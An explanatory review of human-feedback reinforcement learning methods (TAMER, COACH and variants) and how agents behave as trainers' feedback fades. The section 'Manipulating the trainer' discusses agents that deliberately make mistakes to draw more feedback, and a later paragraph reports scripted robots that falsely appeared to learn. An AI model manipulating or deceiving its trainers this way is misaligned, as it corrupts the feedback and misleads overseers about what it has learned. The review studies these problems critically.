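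When they introduced both objects together, the robot correctly stayed still. They gave it a single reward for staying, weaker than the earlier bursts, and it responded by moving forward.

The robot's model calculated its predictions from features of the camera image, so when both objects were in view, it combined what it had learned about each. If, for illustration, the ball raised the prediction for staying to 4 and the cylinder raised the prediction for moving forward to 3, the single reward would have had the same effect as in the last example. MacGlashan and colleagues give the same explanation, that the small reward lowered the target for staying below the value for moving forward.

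They designed this scenario to expose the fault, and they report that TAMER "consistently unlearns" in it but don't give the number of trials. The demonstration shows that weak praise can reverse a behaviour in a working robot, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary trainer would run into the problem.

TAMER also forgot earlier training when the same researchers used it to teach the robot its five ordinary behaviours. It learned the three they trained directly, such as following the ball, but they had to repeat earlier feedback after the robot learned something new. It failed at the two they tried to build from simpler parts. In one, the robot was supposed to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, but after learning about the cylinder, it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

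That forgetting is weaker evidence about fading praise, because feedback about one situation changes the predictions for others that share its features, even if the trainer praises as strongly as ever. The other failure happened instead because TAMER had no way to credit a reward to the long series of actions that led to it.

### How much one weak signal counts

The effect of a weak signal depends on how the program combines it with earlier ones. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a version of TAMER to train a robot, Nexi, to turn, move or stay still depending on the position of an object that the trainer could move. To predict the feedback for an action, the program averaged the labels from the k most similar situations in which the robot had taken that action. They set k to the square root of the number of samples for that action, rounded down, partly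 so that a single mistaken signal would have less effect.

Suppose Nexi's program has 100 samples for an action, so k is 10, and the ten nearest all have a label of 4. If one of those labels becomes a 1, the average drops only to 3.7, still above that of a competing action at 3. The average falls below 3 only if at least four of the ten labels become 1s. (This leaves out a correction that shrinks the labels of less similar samples.) Averaging therefore protects the agent from an occasional weak label, but not from a trainer whose praise stays weak.

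*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to predict feedback from the screen images of a bowling video game. The program stores all the feedback it receives and updates the network whenever a new signal arrives. It also updates the network at regular intervals on a random sample of the stored signals, so the network keeps changing even when the trainer is silent. A step is stored only if the trainer gave feedback that could apply to it, so these extra updates don't treat silence as zero feedback.

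Rehearsing old feedback in this way can undo much of the harm from one weak signal. If the store holds ten labels of +4 for an action and one of +1, which average about 3.7, the latest signal may push the network's prediction down to 2.5, but later updates will tend to pull it back up towards 3.7.

Old labels can become outdated when the trainer's standards change. Knox and Stone expected people to become more demanding as the agent improved, so in 2008 they recommended learning methods that give more weight to recent feedback. Such a learner can follow a trainer who no longer approves of the detour around the green squares. But the more weight it gives to the latest feedback, the more easily a single +1 can undo the effect of a long run of stronger praise.

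Ji and Chen's method offers one way to avoid this problem. It compares feedback only within short windows, so it never compares strong praise from the first minute with weak praise from the tenth.

TAMER programs also differ in how they treat silence. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) suspended learning in their Tetris agent until the next signal arrived, and noted that an earlier version of TAMER did not do this. The trainer of the robot Nexi had a button that switched learning off while the robot continued to act on what it had learned. The trainer could then watch in silence without the risk of altering the learned behaviour, but had to remember to press the button.

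For their grid-world comparison of learning algorithms, MacGlashan and colleagues used a simplified TAMER with a quite different rule:

new Ĥ = old Ĥ + α f

This program adds up feedback without comparing it with a prediction, so even faint praise raises the estimate and a zero leaves it unchanged. The following table compares the three rules for a final action estimated at 4 and a rival action estimated at 3, with α = 0.5.

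| Learning rule | After one +1 | After one silent visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning, with silence as zero | 2.5 (switches) | 2 (switches) |
| TAMER, fitting a prediction | 2.5 (switches) | 4 (stays) |
| Simplified TAMER, adding feedback up | 4.5 (stays) | 4 (stays) |

The simplified version has its own problem, because its estimates depend on how many times the trainer has praised an action. If a trainer praised the detour 20 times with +1 before the agent found a better route, they would have to criticise it 20 times with −1 to bring its estimate back to zero. The fault that MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on the robot can't explain what went wrong for this version in the grid world, because the robot used a full version of TAMER.

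### What happened when Tetris trainers stopped

In Knox and Stone's first Tetris experiment, nine people trained an agent. The average feedback per game rose until the third game, as the games got longer. It then fell sharply, although the games stayed about as long. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and said they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better.

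Knox and Stone's agents mostly kept the same policy from the sixth game on, because the trainers had stopped giving feedback and the program did not treat silence as feedback. Scores still varied, which Knox and Stone attribute to the randomness of Tetris. One agent cleared 809 lines in its ninth game, which noticeably raised the average for that game. The average for the third game had been about 66 lines.

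Knox and Stone later claimed that among Tetris programs that learn a value or feedback function, only theirs clearly does not unlearn. Some of the others ended up clearing less than half as many lines as at their peak. But according to a footnote, the claim rests on training by one of the researchers. The participants' results don't necessarily support it, because most of them stopped training once the agent played well enough, and their agents then stopped learning. The experiment supports TAMER's treatment of silence, but it is a poor test of how the agent would perform with a trainer whose praise keeps getting weaker.

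### The case for learning labels

TAMER works well when feedback depends only on the action, because the labels are consistent. If a correct turn always earns +4, the prediction settles near 4. In the grid world, MacGlashan and colleagues found that their simplified TAMER did slightly better than COACH with this kind of feedback.

Real trainers seem to fall somewhere between applying a fixed standard and giving no feedback once the learner has mastered the task. In Ho and colleagues' longer experiment with a scripted dog, average praise for the early correct steps never fell below about 0.43. If the predicted feedback for a correct step followed this average, only an action with a prediction above about 0.43 could overtake it. Actions that the trainer had criticised or praised only faintly would stay below it.

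A model of the trainer also lets an agent continue the task after the trainer leaves. The agent in Knox and Stone's 2008 paper does this by choosing the actions it predicts the trainer would have praised most. A Q-learning agent that treats feedback as reward can continue alone only if someone switches off learning or the program skips updates on steps without feedback.

The model can even help an agent that keeps learning from another source. Knox and Stone tested this in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), using Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. A coded reward function gave −1 for every time step until the car reached the top. They took models from two earlier training sessions, each with a different trainer, and kept them fixed while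 a reinforcement learning algorithm practised the task.

They tried eight ways of combining the two sources. In one of them, the agent picked the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w Ĥ(s,a)

where Q is what the agent has learned from the coded reward and w is the weight of the trainer's model. The program reduced w by 2% after each attempt at the hill, so after 100 attempts it was at 13% of its starting value and after 500 it was close to zero. Early on, the car relied heavily on a trainer who was no longer there, and later it relied on its own experience.

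Several of the eight methods did better than either the trainer's model alone or reinforcement learning alone, in total reward or in final performance. Knox and Stone made the model's influence fade so that the coded reward would ultimately determine which behaviour was best. Fading did no harm here because the coded reward never stopped. An agent that learns only from a person has no coded reward to keep learning from, and many tasks are hard to describe in a reward function.

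### When the agent meets new situations

A model of the trainer's feedback is most reliable in situations like those the trainer judged. In other situations, the agent still picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, which may be high only because the model is wrong. Suppose ten actions in an unfamiliar state all deserve a feedback of zero, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The agent will choose the action with the highest prediction, which will be about 1.5 on average, although that action deserves zero like the others.

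While the trainer is present, their criticism tends to correct this kind of error. Knox and Stone found that TAMER agents usually explored enough even if they always took the action with the highest prediction, because a good trainer would criticise a bad action until its prediction fell below another action's. But after feedback extinction, the agent can repeat the same bad action indefinitely, because the program learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback.

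As a partial safeguard, Nexi's program shrank predictions that came from dissimilar situations. If two situations differed on one feature by the whole range the robot had seen, a label from one counted half as much in the other. Knox and colleagues added this mainly so that a few early punishments wouldn't make the robot avoid an action completely. The shrinking also limits how strongly the model can favour an action in unfamiliar situations, but if the predictions for all the actions shrink together, the agent may still choose the wrong one.

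New situations can arise because the world changes, for example if someone moves the yellow square, or because the agent's policy changes. In the Mountain Car experiment, the car could learn to reach positions and speeds that it had rarely reached while the trainer was watching. The trainer's model would then have little feedback to base its predictions on. Reducing the model's weight over time limits the damage when those predictions are wrong.

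When feedback is policy-dependent, labels can also become outdated, even in familiar states. Suppose the trainer praised the detour when the dog usually walked through the green squares, and stopped giving feedback before the dog had tried the shortest safe route. The model accurately records the trainer's opinion of the detour at that time, but it will keep recommending the detour even though the dog could now do better.

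Reward models for language models can become outdated in the same way. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. As training changes the answers, the reward model must score more and more answers unlike those that people judged. One remedy is to keep collecting judgements of the learner's current behaviour. Warnell and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues in which the learner prompts people to compare examples of its behaviour during training. These comparisons can keep the reward model up to date only while people keep providing them.

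## COACH and its variants when feedback fades

COACH makes no prediction of the trainer's feedback, so weak praise can't fall short of one. The program stores only a policy, and it changes that policy each time the trainer responds. MacGlashan and colleagues write the change as

Δθ = α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate and f is the feedback. The term ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of action a in state s. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged.

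Take a state with one good action and one bad one. COACH usually turns θ into probabilities with a softmax rule, which for two actions is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where p is the probability of the good action. With θ = 0 the agent picks each action half the time, with θ = 2.2 it picks the good one 90% of the time, and with θ = 4.6 it picks it 99% of the time. Under this rule, feedback on the good action changes θ by α f (1 − p), and feedback on the bad action changes it by −α f p. Any praise for the good action therefore makes it more likely, even if the praise is a quarter as strong as last time. MacGlashan and colleagues contrast this with the TAMER robot that moved forward after a weak reward for staying still.

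### Why the updates lead somewhere

The convergence argument starts from a known formula for how an agent's expected discounted reward, ρ, changes with θ:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

The weight d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. An agent that followed this gradient would improve its policy a little at each step, but it would need to know Q for every action in every state.

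COACH avoids this by sampling. The agent follows its own policy, and dividing by π(s,a) corrects for its trying some actions more often than others. The average update then equals the gradient if the feedback averages Q(s,a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in the state. v(s) doesn't affect the average update because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in one is offset by decreases in others. Setting v(s) to V(s) gives the advantage. If feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

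Real trainers can only estimate the agent's policy, so their feedback will match the advantage only roughly. The argument also requires trainers to keep giving feedback. Advantages shrink as the agent improves but don't reach zero until there is nothing left to gain, and a trainer may stop long before then.

### A policy that stays put

Suppose the trainer of the virtual dog leaves when the dog makes the right choice 90% of the time in every state. With no feedback, θ doesn't change, so the dog will still be right 90% of the time a thousand walks later. If a walk takes four choices, the dog will get through without an error only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time.

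These errors occur because COACH draws actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. Once the trainer has gone, a designer could have the program always take the most probable action instead, and this dog would then walk perfectly. That change would not help a dog that is right 90% of the time because it has learned only nine states out of ten. In the tenth state, the most probable action is wrong, and the dog would take it on every visit.

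The same stability can make the agent hard to correct when the trainer comes back. Suppose the yellow square has moved, so an action the dog takes 99% of the time is now wrong. A criticism of −1 changes θ by only 0.01α, a fiftieth of its effect on an action the dog takes half the time. Arumugam and colleagues saw something like this when they used the original COACH as a baseline in Minecraft. It occasionally became "locked" into repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change that. They suspected the cause was mapping complex images to very few actions.

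### What praise and criticism contribute

Knowing that COACH stops learning when feedback stops, we can ask how much it loses if only one kind of feedback stops. In the two-action example, feedback equal to the advantage is 1 − p for the good action and −p for the bad one. The agent takes the good action with probability p, so the average contribution of praise to the change in θ is

p × (1 − p) × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)²

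and the average contribution of criticism is

(1 − p) × p × p = p²(1 − p)

both multiplied by α. They add up to p(1 − p), and criticism accounts for a share p of the total.

| Probability of the good action, p | Average change in θ, divided by α | Share due to praise | Share due to criticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.99 | about 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

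So at p = 0.9, the agent loses a tenth of its learning if the trainer stops praising and nine tenths if the trainer stops criticising. These shares are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that feedback matches the advantage exactly.

The difference grows over a longer stretch of training. With α = 0.05, an agent with full feedback needs roughly 270 decisions in this state to go from 50% to 90% correct, and another 1,900 to reach 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes about 1,950 decisions if the trainer stops praising at 90% but still criticizes, and about 103,000 if the trainer stops criticizing but still praises.

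The trainer who only criticises also sends only about 50 signals over those 1,950 decisions, while the trainer with full feedback sends one per decision. But they still have to watch every decision to catch the errors, and people seem to do this badly when errors are rare. At p = 0.9, a trainer who misses three in ten errors reduces the agent's learning by 27%, more than twice the loss if all praise stopped.

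The shares are different when trainers don't adjust the strength of their feedback. If they give +1 for every good action and −1 for every bad one, praise and criticism each contribute p(1 − p), so dropping the praise halves the speed of learning at every stage. Learning from the remaining criticism is exactly as fast as learning from full advantage feedback. This works because, as in the convergence argument, silence for good actions and −1 for bad ones is the same as +1 and 0 with a constant subtracted, and the constant doesn't change COACH's average update. A trainer can therefore stop praising without spoiling the result, as long as they criticise every error at full strength.

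A satisficing trainer doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the dog walks through the green squares 40% of the time, takes the detour 40% of the time and takes the shortest safe route 20% of the time. The trainer scolds it for walking through green and stays silent about the other two routes. Under a softmax policy, each scolding raises the dog's preferences for those two routes in proportion to their current probabilities, so the detour gains twice as much as the shortest safe route. By the time the dog stops walking through green, it takes the detour more than twice as often as the shortest safe route, and the trainer has no further objections, so COACH keeps that policy too.

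### Feedback that reaches back

A trainer who responds only occasionally may want one signal to cover a series of actions. COACH allows this with an eligibility trace, a running record of the agent's recent actions. At each step, COACH multiplies the old record by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the latest action's ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a). Feedback changes θ in the direction of the whole record.

Steps without feedback still leave θ unchanged, but the program adds them to the record, so the next signal applies to them too. On the wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for signals of +1 and −1. At 33 milliseconds a step, an action's weight then halves in a little under half a second. For signals of +4 they set λ to 0.9999, so the weight takes nearly four minutes to halve. If the trainer gave a +4 at the end of a two-minute session, the robot's first actions would still have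 about 70% of their full weight.

That suits a trainer who wants to reward a whole manoeuvre, but it is risky if the trainer has been looking away, because a +4 after three minutes of silence also reinforces any mistakes the robot made in that time.

### The grid-world comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and their simplified TAMER on an 8 by 5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had to reach the other corner on the same long edge, avoiding the six squares between them. The shortest safe path took nine moves, with one away from the edge, seven parallel to it and one back.

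A program acted as the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. "Task" feedback was the coded reward function described earlier. "Action" feedback added +1 whenever the agent's move matched an optimal policy. "Improvement" feedback was the advantage, calculated from the agent's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times, cut off any attempt after 1,000 steps, and compared the median number of steps to the goal.

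| Feedback | Q-learning | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Action | Poor | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Improvement | Slow, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Q-learning did badly with action feedback because it learned to collect more praise by not finishing. With improvement feedback, TAMER's median run was very poor at first but caught up with COACH after about 10 attempts. The median does not reflect the 29% of runs that hit the 1,000-step limit on all 100 attempts.

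MacGlashan and colleagues don't say what went wrong in those runs. One possible cause is that the advantage depends on what the agent would do next. A step towards the goal is worth little if the agent would turn round on its next move, so an agent that already walks in circles gets almost no feedback to lead it out. COACH starts with a random policy and changes it gradually, so it is less likely to settle into a circle early.

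The result supports COACH less strongly than the table suggests. The researchers designed COACH for advantage feedback, then tested it with a program that could read the agent's policy and calculate the advantage exactly. Human trainers can't do that, and the people who rated the virtual dog gave negative feedback for steady performance, which should have earned zero. The program also kept giving feedback throughout, though the feedback shrank as the agent improved. The experiment therefore tests learning from weakening praise, but not what happens after feedback stops.

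COACH's performance under action feedback is perhaps more encouraging for ordinary use, since it did nearly as well as the algorithm built for that kind of feedback. A designer who doesn't know which kind of trainer the agent will have might therefore reasonably prefer COACH.

### Five behaviours on a robot

The wheeled robot provided a test with a human trainer, one of MacGlashan and colleagues themselves. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, all with the same settings:

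- going to the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far
- following the ball
- travelling back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- going to the cylinder

For the last of these, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave it a single +4 reward on arrival. The long trace spread that reward over the turning, approaching and stopping that got it there. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

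COACH still worked as praise tapered off in the way described earlier. But the trainer was there throughout, and each behaviour took two minutes or less to train, which is too short to find out whether small faults would have persisted unnoticed. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the preference for an action directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so the convergence argument doesn't strictly cover it.

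### Deep COACH keeps learning in silence

Arumugam and colleagues developed Deep COACH, which extends COACH to a neural network that chooses actions in Minecraft from screen images. The network adds many parameters to adjust, and a person can give only so much feedback, so Deep COACH reuses each signal many times. When the trainer responds, the program stores the signal with up to 10 of the most recent steps as a "window". At every step, it draws 16 windows at random and updates the policy from them, whether or not the trainer has just responded.

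At every step, this variant of COACH also adds a term that raises the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread over the actions. The researchers wanted to keep the probabilities close to even so that a few feedback signals would be enough to change the most probable action and the trainer could see the effect. Because the term applies at every step, the policy keeps changing after the trainer stops giving feedback, unlike in the original COACH.

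The replayed feedback and the entropy term can push the policy in opposite directions. Suppose the policy has two actions and takes the correct one with probability p, whose log-odds are θ. Suppose also that every stored signal was ±1, correct, and given when the two actions were equally likely. Deep COACH weights each stored step by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the feedback was given. The replayed feedback then pushes θ up by 2p(1 − p) on average, while the entropy term, with the researchers' setting of 1.5, pushes it down by 1.5θp(1 − p). The two balance at θ = 1.33, where p is about 0.79.

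Without feedback, an agent at p = 0.6 would therefore improve to 0.79, and one at 0.9 would fall to the same value. The fall wouldn't change the agent's behaviour, because Deep COACH always takes the most probable action. But if the state appears only a quarter as often in the stored windows as on the agent's present path, the balance point drops to about 0.58, which leaves little margin for other disturbances.

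In one of the two Minecraft tasks, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of a room, but late in training it sometimes cut through the middle. The researchers attributed this to a few updates from replayed windows. The agent almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some trials with Deep TAMER, this kind of forgetting became irreversible.

Weighting stored steps gives some protection against outdated praise. If the trainer praised the detour when the dog took it half the time, and the dog now takes it 5% of the time, the replayed praise has a tenth of its original weight. But if the dog still takes the detour as often as before, the old praise keeps its full weight, and replay will strengthen the habit without further feedback from the trainer.

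As expected, the trainers gave mostly criticism at the start and needed to give less praise later. Towards the end of the walking task, feedback increased to correct occasional forgetting, then almost stopped. Fewer than 100 signals over 10 to 15 minutes were enough for each task. Both trainers had again co-written the paper, and there were only five trials of one task and three of the other. The theory behind the update also requires the agent to pick actions at random according to its policy, but Arumugam and colleagues deliberately dropped this requirement because random actions made the agent's behaviour too hard for a trainer to interpret.

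### Episodic COACH

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* examines how COACH behaves with three kinds of feedback: the one-step reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's target policy, and the advantage. The abstract says COACH can behave sub-optimally with all three, but the body argues this only for the first two and says COACH should converge with advantage feedback.

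The paper criticizes COACH for ignoring the discount factor. In its example, an agent can go left, for a reward of 4 followed by 10, or right, for a reward of 10 followed by nothing. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is the better choice only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when γ is 0.5, where left is worth 9 and right is worth 10.

Episodic COACH, or E-COACH, fixes this by multiplying each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. It also lets the trace build up without decay. The paper proves that this version converges under all three kinds of feedback. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, with 10 runs for each combination, E-COACH and Q-learning both earned high rewards with all three. Q-learning had done poorly with advantage feedback in the 2017 comparison, and the difference suggests that the earlier result depended partly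 on the grid and the settings.

A step without feedback still changes nothing in E-COACH, because the update is multiplied by the feedback. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a signal 20 steps into a walk has 12% of the effect of a signal at the start, so the program learns slowly from a rare error late in the walk.

The other feature matters when a trainer stops praising. Because the trace doesn't decay, an action gets credit or blame for all the feedback that follows it. The proof for advantage feedback relies on praise and criticism at later steps cancelling out. Suppose going up at a fork leads to five further choices that the dog gets right 90% of the time, and going left leads to none. With full advantage feedback, those five choices contribute zero on average. If the trainer drops the praise but still criticises errors, they contribute −0.09 each, or −0.45 in total before discounting.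 The dog could then learn to avoid going up, even if it is the right way, because it gets scolded on that path.

The original COACH with λ = 0 doesn't have this problem, because each signal affects only the action it follows. A short trace limits the problem. So the result that a trainer can safely drop praise holds for immediate feedback, and becomes less reliable the more earlier actions each signal affects.

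### Learning from a critic or a model instead

A designer may not want learning to stop whenever the trainer does. Sow and Taylor (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, add a critic to COACH, a second learner that estimates the value V(s) of each state from past feedback. Their algorithm, VR-COACH, treats feedback as reward and replaces f in the update with

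f + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. When the trainer is silent, f is zero but the rest usually isn't, so the policy keeps changing. Sow and Taylor present this as a benefit, and at first it may well be one. A turn that leads to a state where the trainer used to give praise still counts as good.

But the critic also learns from the absence of feedback. Suppose the dog's last square before the goal has a value of 0.9, a square on the detour has a value of 0.5, and the dog keeps reaching the goal without praise. At a critic learning rate of 0.01, which Sow and Taylor used in one of their tests, each walk lowers the last square's estimated value by 1%. After 59 walks it is below 0.5, and the program begins to favour the detour, whose value hasn't changed because the dog hasn't been there. This is a slower form of the behavioural extinction seen in Q-learning, and COACH avoids it because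 it has no critic.

Sow and Taylor's experiments don't show whether this happens in practice. VR-COACH learned faster than COACH and TAMER on the Mountain Car problem, but the trainer was a program that gave +1 or −1 for every action. In a bowling game with 10 human trainers, Deep TAMER did better after 15 minutes than the deep versions of COACH and VR-COACH.

In *GUIDE* (2024), trainers rate the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a window, so the program gets a number at every step instead of waiting for a key press. According to Ji and Chen, it uses these ratings to train a model of the trainer, which supplies the feedback once the person has left. The agent can then keep improving past the 90% at which COACH would have stopped. But it now depends on a learned model of feedback, which is least reliable in situations the trainer never judged.

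### When the last signals are wrong

COACH's stability has another drawback, because it preserves the effects of wrong feedback as well as those of correct feedback. Li (2024), in *CANOR COACH*, notes that repeated requests for feedback may exhaust people and lead them to give wrong answers. If a trainer gives +1 or −1 and is wrong 30% of the time, the average signal is only 40% as strong as it would be without errors. At 45% wrong, it is 10% as strong, and the agent needs ten times as much feedback to change its policy by the same amount on average.

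*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) argues that correct signals would eventually outweigh wrong ones if feedback were unlimited, but reports that wrong signals significantly harm Deep COACH, especially when feedback is limited. A decline in feedback creates that situation. A tired trainer's last few signals may be the least accurate of the session, and few correct ones follow to outweigh them.

Both works train a classifier to pick out suspicious feedback. In *CANDERE-COACH*, agents did better on a pole-balancing task when the program also corrected the labels it suspected. Li used programmed teachers, whose errors may not resemble those of a tired person. Such a filter can remove wrong feedback, but it can't help when the trainer misses an error or sees it and doesn't respond. For COACH, those missing criticisms are the larger loss, since they contain most of what a nearly competent agent still has to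 learn.

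## Ways to keep the trainer giving feedback

Some researchers have looked for ways to keep the trainer involved so that they give more feedback. Li and colleagues call this involvement "engagement" and measure it by how long people train the agent, how much feedback they give and how often they give it. These measures can move in different directions. For example, someone who trains for twice as long but gives the same amount of feedback gives it half as often. None of them measures whether the feedback was right, so a more engaged trainer won't necessarily produce a better agent.

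Two experiments with TAMER agents that learned to play Tetris tried to raise engagement and then tested how well the agents played.

### An agent that plays worse when feedback slackens

In the first, Knox and colleagues studied 79 undergraduates. Telling people that they were only critiquing a recording had not changed how often they gave feedback, so this time the researchers made the agent's behavior depend on how often it received feedback. They expected that if the agent played badly whenever its trainer gave less feedback, it would get more feedback and learn more from it.

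The 19 people in the greedy group trained an ordinary agent, which always made the move with the highest predicted feedback. The 30 people in the reactive group trained an agent that tended to make worse moves when their feedback became less frequent. The researchers paired each of the 30 people in the yoked group with someone in the reactive group. A yoked agent's play got worse when the paired person's feedback became less frequent, whatever its own trainer did. If bad moves draw more feedback just because they are bad, the reactive and yoked groups should give equal amounts. If it matters that the bad moves come when the trainer's own feedback drops, the reactive group should give more.

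To calculate the frequency, the program updated two totals after each move:

a = 0.2 × old a, plus 1 if the trainer gave feedback

b = 0.2 × old b, plus 1

frequency = a / b

The agent ranked the possible moves by predicted feedback and picked one of five at random: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one or the worst. The less often the trainer gave feedback, the more likely the agent was to pick a poor move.

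With these numbers, the frequency depends mostly on the trainer's response to the latest move. If the trainer has responded to every move so far, the frequency is 1. It falls to 0.2 after one move without a response and to 0.04 after a second, and a single response then raises it to about 0.81. The agent therefore reacted to almost any silence, even when the trainer had watched a good move and saw no need to comment.

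In the full sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups, and the greedy agents learned best (p = 0.015 against the reactive group and p = 0.024 against the yoked group). The researchers tested every agent with learning frozen and had it always choose its top-ranked move, so the reactive and yoked agents scored lower because they had learned less, not because they made deliberate mistakes during the test.

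Knox and colleagues then looked only at successful trainers, those whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines a game, reasoning that an agent that can't yet play has no good moves to give up. They also left out the first 160 moves. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave the most feedback, but its lead over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Even that result could come from how the researchers selected the trainers. They kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 reactive ones, partly because dropping one member of a pair meant dropping the other. Training an agent that keeps making bad moves may also take more persistence. If so, the successful reactive trainers would be keener than the successful greedy ones, and might have given more feedback for that reason even if the misbehaviour had no effect. The article's introduction nevertheless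 presents the increase in feedback as a general finding, as does *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, a 2013 conference paper by Li, Hung and colleagues.

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for why the greedy agents learned best. One is that feedback on deliberately bad moves is less useful, because it helps the agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, while the agent needs to tell the best move from the second best. Such feedback may also do harm, because the agent's simple linear model can become more accurate about bad moves at the expense of good ones. The other explanation is that misbehaviour frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse. To test between these explanations, the researchers suggest retraining each agent on the same moves but with labels from a fixed scoring rule. If the greedy agents still did better, the choice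 of moves would explain the difference.

### Manipulating the trainer

Knox and colleagues describe an agent that misbehaves to regain attention as manipulating its trainer. They also consider milder descriptions, such as communication that the trainer may or may not consciously understand, and a harsher one, in which the agent punishes the trainer for not paying attention. Their agent intended none of this, since it had no model of how trainers react and followed a rule the researchers had written. But a more capable agent that could predict how its actions affect people might choose to misbehave to get attention. Knox and colleagues point out that such an action is meant to change the trainer, so it is neither exploitation (taking the action that seems best) nor exploration (trying another action to learn about it).

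They conclude that an agent able to manipulate its trainer "should not necessarily use that power", and that designers should ask when more training is worth the person's effort. They suggest instead an agent that calls on the trainer only when it lacks confidence in its decisions.

In the same article, Knox and colleagues call it ethically questionable to deceive people for the sake of performance, and they note that the deception in their first experiment brought no benefit. Deliberate mistakes are hard to reconcile with this view, because they mislead the trainer about what the agent has learned.

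The false evidence could also distort the feedback. If people's feedback resembles the advantage, an agent that started making mistakes on purpose would get more criticism and stronger praise, even from a trainer whose attention had never lapsed. A trainer who was deliberately tapering praise would see the agent get worse each time they withheld it, and might conclude that the agent still needed constant praise.

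Robots can also mislead teachers by seeming to learn when they don't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness convinced people that it was adapting. They exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to help it. An interface that only makes an agent seem more attentive could therefore increase engagement without improving the agent.

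### Showing trainers how the agent is doing

Li and colleagues tried a more open approach in their 2015 study. They recruited people online to train a Tetris agent at home, as often as they liked over seven days, and analysed the data from 51 of them. Nineteen saw a bar graph above the board showing the agent's uncertainty about each move, 16 saw a similar graph showing how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and the other 16, the control group, saw no graph.

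The program measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from the three most similar boards on which the trainer had given feedback, so any feedback, right or wrong, lowered the bars for similar boards.

| Group | Training time | Moves trained | Amount of feedback | Final score (lines per game) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Saw performance | 2.2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1,242 |
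| Saw uncertainty | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 645 |

The middle columns show multiples of the control group's average. Both increases in feedback were statistically significant (p = 0.03 for the performance group and p < 0.02 for the uncertainty group). Their exact size is unclear because the 2013 paper reports them as "165% more" and "390% more", which would mean about 2.7 and 4.9 times the control group's feedback.

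On either reading, the performance group gave more feedback in total but less per move. Its rate per move was about 30% of the control group's (1.7 divided by 5.7), or about 40% using the 2013 wording. So a trainer can be more engaged on two of Li and colleagues' measures and less engaged on the third. The uncertainty group's rate was about 30% to 45% higher than the control group's.

Feedback declined in every group, most slowly in the uncertainty group. Everyone in the control group had stopped training by 2,800 moves. The performance group kept giving feedback for much longer, but after 6,000 moves only people in the uncertainty group were still giving it. The feedback curves combine all the trainers in a group, so they don't show whether feedback lasted longer because individuals slowed down less or because fewer of them quit.

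The uncertainty group gave the most feedback but had the agents with the lowest final scores, while the performance group had the agents with the highest. Neither group's scores differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty group and p = 0.27 for the performance group), and these were one-tailed tests, so the usual two-tailed tests would roughly double both p-values. Li and colleagues still conclude that showing performance improves the agent, but the differences in score don't justify that conclusion. The experiment does show that a simple graph can greatly increase feedback without clearly improving the agent's play.

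Li and colleagues suspected that the uncertainty graph had distracted people from the game. After the first 300 moves, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of boards than the other groups did, and within that group, people whose feedback was more focused had better agents. To test this, the researchers added random praise or criticism to some of the moves in the control group's records that had received no feedback, then trained new agents on the result. With random feedback on a quarter of those moves, the agents scored about as low as the uncertainty group's.

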